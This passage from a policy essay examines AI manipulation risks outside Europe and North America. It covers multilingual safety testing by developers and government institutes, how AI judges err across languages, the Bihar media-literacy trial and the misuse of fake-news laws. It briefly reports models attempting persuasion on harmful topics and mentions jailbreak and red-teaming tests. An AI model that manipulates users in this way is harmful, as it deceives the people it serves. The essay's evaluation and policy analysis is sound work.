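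Outsiders have compared some of these companies' models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often a model tries to persuade someone when asked to, not how often it succeeds. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics. The later GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, while Gemini 3 Pro tried more often than its predecessor.

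Chinese researchers have studied persuasion too. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 422*, describes their risk assessment of frontier models, which included an experiment with about 9,000 people. More capable models tended to be more persuasive.

### What the EU asks for

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The manipulation it covers is the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, uses the same four risks in a sample framework for developers. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

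The code has led companies to write about manipulation, but not to test for it in many languages. OpenAI's framework also serves as its public summary of how it follows the code, and the framework's section on manipulation describes no test in any language. OpenAI evidently doesn't read the code as requiring a test for each language or region.

A stricter reading of the EU's AI Act might not help people outside Europe much. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, so a duty to test in more languages would probably cover EU languages such as Bulgarian before others such as Bengali.

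### Joint testing by governments

Governments have done more than companies to publish tests in other languages. An international network of government AI safety institutes jointly tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise. Kenya took part, but the department lists no government from South Asia or Latin America.

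The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), but had no category for manipulation.

The full results are in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes gave two open models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, and both an AI judge and human reviewers assessed the replies. Safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. An even split would give about 120 prompts per category in each language, few enough that a gap of less than ten points between two languages could easily be due to chance.

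A later exercise, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2025), tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, for data leaks, fraud and hacking. It came closer to testing for manipulation, because fraud usually depends on deceiving somebody. But testing whether an agent will take part in fraud doesn't measure how many people the fraud would fool.

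In November and December 2024, Singapore's technology regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence also held what the Singapore AI Safety Institute calls the first multicultural and multilingual red-teaming challenge. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to provoke models into bad behaviour, mainly into repeating cultural stereotypes. A manipulation test would need the same kind of local knowledge, but repeating a stereotype is not necessarily an attempt to change anyone's mind.

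At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, leading developers made voluntary commitments that included stronger multilingual testing. They could meet that commitment by adding only tests of refusals, without testing for manipulation.

| Tester | What it tested | Where, or in which languages | Did it measure effects on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, for Gemini 3 Pro's release | Changes in beliefs and behaviour | Britain | Yes |
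| Akbulut and colleagues | The same, on three subjects | Britain, the United States and India, with materials in English | Yes |
| OpenAI | No set manipulation test before release; misuse investigations afterwards | Wherever people use its services | No |
| International network of institutes | Safeguards against five kinds of harm | Ten languages | No |
| Singapore's red-teaming challenge | Cultural stereotypes | Nine Asian countries | No |

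Industry guidance also leaves out manipulation. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on multilingual testing explains how dialect, unusual spelling or a mixture of languages in one message can weaken safeguards, but it covers only weapons and hacking.

### Why a test can't simply be translated

A translated test can be grammatical and still fail to measure the risk in another country. An American test might include a request to frighten voters about cuts to Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Translated into Bengali, that request would show little about the model's danger in Bangladesh, where a useful test might involve a false rumour that one community has burned another's homes. One lesson of the joint exercise was that translations need to fit the local culture.

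But local tests are harder to compare. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, used different policies in India and Britain. A tester who wants both realism and a fair comparison needs some tasks that are the same everywhere and some that local people write, which makes the test longer.

Developers usually use another AI model to assess the thousands of replies these tests produce, and the joint exercise found that AI judges were not equally reliable across languages. Their errors can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are manipulative in both English and Kiswahili, and the AI judge catches 90% of these in English but only 50% in Kiswahili. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies in each language, the measured rate would be 10.8% in English and 6.8% in Kiswahili, even though the true rate is 10% in both.

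Testers can correct this if they know how often the judge is wrong:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For Kiswahili, this gives (6.8 − 2) ÷ (50 − 2), or 10%. To estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points, Kiswahili speakers would have to find about 96 manipulative replies. If one reply in ten is manipulative, they would need to read about 960, which would take 16 hours at a minute each. Several people should read each reply, because people also disagree about what counts as manipulation. Paying them would still cost a modest amount, but finding speakers with the right training may be harder.

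Even a perfect judge could measure only what the model writes. As Akbulut and colleagues argue, a manipulation attempt succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so a test without people can't establish success. Simulated users cost less than human participants, but they are only as realistic as the model that simulates them, so a model that writes poor Hausa would be unconvincing as a Hausa speaker.

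Human studies cost more, but probably still little for a company that trains frontier models. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues averaged about 1,100 participants each. At £8 per participant in pay and bonuses (an invented figure), repeating the studies on all three subjects in six more countries would take about 20,000 people and cost about £160,000. Translation, local researchers and ethical review would add to that, and the company would have to repeat some of the work for each major model.

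Time and access are more serious obstacles. A developer may have only weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Crowd-working websites can supply hundreds of British participants quickly, but they have few users in many of the places where people worry most about manipulation. Researchers there might have to recruit in person and run the tests by voice for people who read little. Researchers also can't ethically deceive participants into serious harm, so every such test has to use small stakes.

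### Developers' reasons and the replies to them

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing before release, and its strongest example is influence operations. The argument is partly convincing, because an operator's requests often look innocent individually and the pattern appears only across many accounts. Monitoring also covers every country where people use the service, which no experiment could do.

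However, monitoring can be slow. OpenAI banned the accounts behind the Rwandan network only after outside researchers had exposed it. Monitoring also can't cover open models that people run on their own computers. And it is designed to catch users who misuse a model, whereas a test with participants measures how the model affects the user. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage.

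Google DeepMind also stresses that this research is new. In its framework, the company argues that manipulation calls for less costly protection than some other dangers because the harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself. It uses this argument to decide how strongly to guard a model against theft, not where to test it. But the argument depends on social defences, which are safer to assume in Germany than in Mali.

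The frameworks are also meant for extreme harm. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. A company can reasonably reserve its strictest procedures for disasters and handle lesser harms elsewhere. But manipulation often causes harm through many small incidents, such as stolen savings, a lost local election or houses burned on one street. Each of these would fall far below OpenAI's thresholds, and a test designed to rule out disasters would give a company little reason to look for them.

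## Where should safety effort go first?

Companies and funders appear to have spent little on protecting people in Africa, South Asia and Latin America from AI manipulation. The case for shifting AI safety effort towards these regions also assumes that manipulation affects more people there and that low spending so far makes the first improvements cheap. Nobody has shown that more people are affected there, and only some of the possible improvements are cheap.

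### More people, little money and cheap gains

A person who believes a fake is more likely to go on believing it where nobody corrects it. This claim is better supported than one based on population. About half the world's people live in the three regions, so a problem that was equally severe everywhere would affect more people there than in Europe and North America, but population alone doesn't show how many people are deceived. AI's share of fact-checked falsehoods is about the same in Europe as in India and Bangladesh, and low internet use still limits how many people AI manipulation reaches directly in much of Africa.

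UNESCO ran 26 media-literacy programmes in 59 countries and regions in 2022 and 2023 for just under $5 million, or about $85,000 each, according to Democratic Erosion's research brief *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024). Safety researchers work overwhelmingly in English, and developers have hardly tested for manipulation in other languages. Low spending doesn't prove that more money would help, though, because funders may also neglect a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

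Some first steps would be cheap, such as running a first manipulation test in Hausa. That test could reveal failures that nobody has looked for, while another test in English would probably repeat earlier results. Other steps, such as building a network of fact-checkers, are expensive from the start. Schroeder and colleagues argue that governments and companies have a window to set up safeguards while many Africans remain offline.

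### Halving the harm in two countries

The invented countries A and B each have ten campaigns a year. One campaign leaves 80,000 lasting false beliefs in A and 90,000 in B. Harm is the product of attempts, reach, effect, persistence and consequence, so halving any one of them halves the harm. The factor that takes the least effort to halve may differ between the two countries.

Journalists and platforms in Country A already correct 60% of false beliefs, and would have to correct 80% to halve the number that last. In Country B they correct only 10% and would have to reach 55%, which could take years. Stopping five of the ten campaigns would halve the harm in either country. Halving the consequences would too, for example by having police protect a threatened street before a rumour brings a crowd there.

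Smaller steps also have different results in the two countries.

| Step | Lasting false beliefs prevented a year in A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one of the ten campaigns | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| Correct another 10% of false beliefs | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Teach a tenth of adults, halving their chance of believing a false claim | 40,000 | 45,000 |

The same improvement in fact-checking prevents twice as much harm in A as in B, because campaigns in A reach twice as many people. A funder would therefore get better value in B only if the improvement cost less than half as much there. Lower wages in B make that possible, but B may also lack trained editors and ways to get corrections to people.

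### Four other views of what should come first

Some people would put catastrophic risks first, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control. With eight billion people alive, a research programme that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Many of those lives would be in the countries discussed here, and nobody has linked nearly that many deaths to AI manipulation. The argument depends on whether anyone can tell that a programme reduces the risk by that much. Work on manipulation offers smaller benefits that are easier to measure.

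The two kinds of work compete for a developer's safety staff and a foundation's budget. But a Malian fact-checker could not easily switch to research on controlling advanced AI, and testing whether models refuse harmful requests in more languages also helps block requests for help with weapons. Uncertainty about how much harm manipulation does therefore justifies moving only a modest share of safety budgets.

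Others would fix media and institutions instead of AI. Van Damme calls deepfakes a systemic problem rather than a technological one, and traces it to weak media and the business of selling people's attention. Fact-checkers' records support this view. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites data from 49 fact-checking organisations in which real images in a false context were the most common kind of visual misinformation in 2026, ahead of AI-generated images. In *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (Masih, 2025), Sumitra Badrinathan, a political scientist who studies misinformation in India, says that AI makes the problem more dangerous but that "we haven't yet solved the non-AI misinformation problem".

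This is a good reason for funders to spend more on newsrooms than on deepfake detectors. It is a weaker reason for AI companies to do less, because they can test their own models in Quechua even though they cannot reform Ecuador's courts.

A third view is that developers should just improve their models, because everyone benefits from a safer one. The benefits sometimes spread across languages, as with the open model Qwen3.5. But Olmo was much less safe in translation than in English, so developers cannot assume that safety in English carries over. A generally better model can also write more convincing propaganda in languages it previously wrote badly.

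Many researchers want the affected countries to set the agenda. Schroeder and colleagues cite Okolo (2025) on how automated disinformation interacts with weak institutions, uneven infrastructure and limited regulatory capacity, all of which vary by country. Raghavendra's *Safeguarding Information Integrity in the Age of AI* proposes a consortium of Global South countries to fund research and write guidelines suited to local conditions. International IDEA's *Safeguarding Democracy*, which covers seven countries that voted in 2024, recommends locally owned rules on AI and more support for independent media and civic education.

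Some regional cooperation has begun. In September 2025, a conference for West Africa and the Sahel adopted the Praia Declaration, which sets out principles for fighting disinformation while protecting free expression. Timcke and Schroeder of Research ICT Africa explain why such cooperation matters in a chapter of Ncube and colleagues' volume. Regulators with little data of their own often rely on evidence from other countries. Platforms also depend on workers in the Global South, which gives governments some bargaining power, but only if they coordinate so that a company cannot move the jobs to a neighbour with weaker rules.

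Local leadership is compatible with the other three views, and it would improve the work because local people know which rumours and insults a test should include. But it is hard to decide who speaks for a country. If only the government does, the organisers of Ethiopia's "media army" would set the country's agenda.

### The Bihar classroom trial

Media-literacy teaching has better experimental evidence than the other options. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025, *American Political Science Review*) reports a randomised trial of a course on misinformation in Bihar, India's poorest state. The researchers enrolled 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages and randomly chose about half of the villages for the course.

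The course had four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students learned to judge sources, notice their own biases and talk to relatives who share falsehoods. In one exercise, a student played a parent repeating a false claim at dinner and another tried to respond. Students in the other villages took four classes in conversational English, so that both groups had a similar experience apart from the content.

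The researchers surveyed students in the weeks after the course. About four months after it ended, they telephoned a random subset of 2,059 students and one parent or guardian of each. The table gives differences from the English-class group in standard deviations.

| Skill | Soon after the course | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Students telling true health claims from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
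| Students deciding which health claims to share | 0.21 | Not reported |
| Students judging how far to trust sources | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Students telling true political stories from false ones | Not tested | 0.31 |
| Parents telling true health claims from false ones | Not tested | 0.27 |

Amar and colleagues estimate that the course moved the typical student from the 50th to the 61st percentile. The political result matters most for manipulation because students must have applied general skills to new claims. The classes covered only health, and the political stories went viral during the 2024 general election, after the course ended. Students also became slightly more sceptical of true health claims at first, but the researchers could no longer detect this after four months.

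The trial measured survey answers, not what students shared or did. The course had no overall effect on two tests of behaviour, one of which asked students to volunteer to dispel rumours, though boys became more willing to act. The two groups had teachers from different backgrounds, so better teaching may explain part of the difference. The tests contained no AI-made videos, and checking a claim's source may not help someone who is sure they have seen a politician say it.

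The full cost was about $4.84 per student. Amar and colleagues estimate it could fall below $1 if existing public-school teachers taught the classes and one-off expenses were left out. But they had hired outside teachers because Bihar's schools have overworked staff and high absenteeism, so nobody has tested the cheaper version. The Wire's *Can Media Literacy Help Battle Misinformation* also lists inadequate teacher training among the main barriers to such courses, along with a lack of dedicated funding and coordinated policy.

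### Short courses, text messages and warning labels

A much shorter course in the same state had failed. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, by Badrinathan, tested an hour of in-person training on 1,224 people during India's 2019 election. Democratic Erosion reports that, two weeks later, trained participants were no better on average at telling true stories from false ones. Supporters of other parties had improved, but supporters of the governing BJP had got worse, especially at recognising false stories that favoured their party.

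The longer course showed no such partisan split. That could be because it ran for months, because it avoided politics or because teenagers are less attached to parties. The researchers also had to estimate each household's party from interviews with local leaders, which may have hidden a difference.

Democratic Erosion reviewed nine earlier media-literacy courses in the Global South and found positive effects for four, no effect for two and mixed results for three. Amar and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that every earlier course had produced null results. However, researchers had tested only four of the nine for lasting effects, and only one of those four produced an improvement that persisted.

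About 9,000 people in Kenya took a five-day course by text message. A version about how false posts exploit emotions worked better than one about faulty reasoning. Athey, Cersosimo and colleagues (2022), in *Emotion- versus Reasoning-Based Drivers of Misinformation Sharing*, found that 88% of the courses' effect on sharing remained about two months later, so a course does not always have to be long. But the Kenyans had answered Facebook advertisements, while only 11.5% of the Bihar students owned a phone, so a cheap text-message course may not suit people who are mostly offline.

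Single prompts have less effect. *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2024) tested several on about 15,000 Facebook users. A reminder to think about accuracy reduced the sharing of false posts by 4.9%. Warning flags had no measurable effect. That is a poor sign for rules that rely on labels, though a flag on a false claim differs from a notice that AI made a video.

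People also have to pay attention to the corrections they receive. Africa Check sent South Africans its fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months. Those who could earn small payments by answering quizzes about the fact-checks became slightly better at judging new stories, while those without this incentive hardly improved.

### What the options cost and how well they work

The Bihar results allow a rough comparison of costs. Four months after the course, students' resistance to false health claims was 0.33 standard deviations higher. If resistance follows a normal distribution, that shift would reduce the share of people who believe a claim from 5% to about 2.4%, close to the halving assumed for countries A and B. If half of people believed the claim, the same shift would reduce that share only to about 37%.

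Teaching a million adults in B at $4.84 each would cost $4.84 million and prevent 45,000 lasting false beliefs a year, or about $108 per belief. Stopping one campaign would prevent twice as many, so it would be better value if it cost less than $9.7 million. If the $1 version of the course worked equally well, that threshold would fall to $2 million. A small team of investigators costs much less than that, but operators can often start again after their accounts are closed. If only one investigation in ten ended a campaign for good, each success would cost as much as ten investigations.

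The comparison leaves out some of the benefit of teaching, because students can use the same skills against health hoaxes and scams, not just ten political campaigns. But it also favors teaching by assuming that the effect lasts a year. If the effect disappeared after the trial's four months, the cost per belief would triple.

| Option | Factor it mainly reduces | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
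|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in local languages | Attempts and effect | Tests have revealed large safety gaps in some models | They help only if the developer then fixes the model |
| Shared detection tools | Persistence | Experts have settled disputes over recordings in Ghana and Mexico | Detectors fail on poor files and ignore falsehoods made without AI |
| Funding for fact-checkers | Persistence | They had already debunked 35% of the false viral messages in a three-country WhatsApp study | Nobody posted the corrections in the groups |
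| Labelling rules | Effect | Some Brazilian campaigns labelled their AI content | Many others did not, and warning flags had no effect in Kenya and Nigeria |
| Media-literacy teaching | Effect | The Bihar trial and the Kenyan text messages | Nobody has shown that it works against AI-made video |
| Removal of abusive accounts | Attempts | OpenAI and Anthropic have closed accounts behind operations in Rwanda and Bangladesh | Operators can return or switch to another model |

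AI companies should start by removing accounts and testing in local languages, since both are cheap for them and neither gives a government new power over speech. Funders have better reasons to support teaching and fact-checking, which also work against falsehoods made without AI. Funding for fact-checking would probably do more good if some of it went to getting corrections onto local radio and into messaging groups. Labelling rules have the weakest evidence of the six.

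### When governments use false-news laws against critics

Laws against false content can do more harm than the content itself. Ncube and colleagues report that governments in Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania have used vague "fake news" laws to silence journalists and activists. Tanzania's Cybercrimes Act bans false information and also punishes people who obstruct investigations. Maxence Melo is a founder of JamiiForums, the platform whose Kiswahili moderation satisfied most of its users. Prosecutors used the Act against him after he refused to hand over information about some of its users.

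In Bangladesh, police arrested the writer Mushtaq Ahmed under the Digital Security Act in May 2020 over Facebook posts criticising the government's handling of the pandemic. He died in prison nine months later. AI gives governments another excuse for such arrests, as in the detention of two journalists under a Mexican state's AI disinformation law. An official can say that an embarrassing video is synthetic and then treat anyone who reports on it as a suspect.

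Monitoring carries a similar risk even without a new law. Raghavendra praises a unit that the state government of Karnataka, in southern India, funded during the 90 days before a general election. The unit scanned more than 8.4 million posts, identified 182,450 "threats" and carried out 537 fact-checks, and 18 cases led to police reports. There was only one fact-check for every 340 threats, so most people whose posts were flagged probably never found out. A state government also has allies and opponents in a general election, which is a good reason to give such work to an independent body.

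Ncube and colleagues recommend transparent, narrowly defined laws that are drafted with civil society and reviewed by judges. A ban on faking a candidate's withdrawal is narrow enough for a court to apply, while a ban on "false information that causes alarm" covers almost anything a government dislikes. But narrow wording protects people only if judges are independent, so the same law could be reasonable in Brazil and dangerous in Ethiopia.

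Outside help can also strengthen governments that run influence operations themselves. A ministry could use donated monitoring software to find its critics, or cite one mistaken result from a deepfake detector to dismiss a genuine recording. Fact-checkers may not be free to correct the government. Schroeder and colleagues cite research from Ethiopia and Mali in which pressure steered fact-checkers away from sensitive political claims. A donor could therefore pay for hundreds of fact-checks there without correcting any of the state's propaganda.

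Avoiding governments altogether would also have a drawback. The Bihar course reached remote villages because a state agency, Jeevika, recruited students and lent its libraries, and many parents said they trusted the agency. But working with Jeevika meant that the researchers avoided political topics in class and could not ask students directly which party they supported. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports a related worry that governments may not adopt the course if their politicians benefit from falsehoods. A health course is a reasonable compromise in such places, since the students in Bihar applied its lessons to politics as well.

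### What each organisation could do

A developer could repeat its manipulation tests with people in several more countries, at modest cost, and publish the results for each country. It could also investigate misuse in more languages and close the accounts it finds, whichever party they support. Investigators have documented several such closures, but nobody has measured whether they reduced the number of people misled.

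Platforms have some of the best-tested options. They could occasionally remind users about accuracy, which had a small effect in Kenya and Nigeria at almost no cost. They could also hire reviewers for some languages before others and publish what changed. Until Meta can show that Community Notes work in small languages, it has good reason to keep paying fact-checkers who work in them.

The international network of safety institutes could add manipulation to its joint tests, which already cover Kiswahili and Telugu. It would need partner governments in South Asia and Latin America, and native speakers to check the AI judges.

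The most useful experiment to fund would be a trial of the low-cost version of the Bihar course, taught by ordinary teachers and tested on AI-made videos as well as written claims. A follow-up in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Adults need a separate trial, because they vote and most of them are no longer in school. Funders could also give independent fact-checkers multi-year grants, so that losing a single donor would do less damage.

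An electoral body could prepare for a fake video of a candidate withdrawing just before the vote, which is the hardest kind of fake to correct in time. Such fakes have circulated in Bangladesh and Argentina. The electoral body could agree in advance with parties, radio stations and platforms on one official channel for announcing withdrawals, and tell voters to ignore any that do not appear there, though no trial has tested this remedy. Electoral bodies can also instruct parties directly, as India's Election Commission did in 2024 when it told them to take down deepfakes within three hours of an order. Such a rule needs a quick appeal to an independent court, because a wrongful removal just before a vote can be as hard to undo as a fake.
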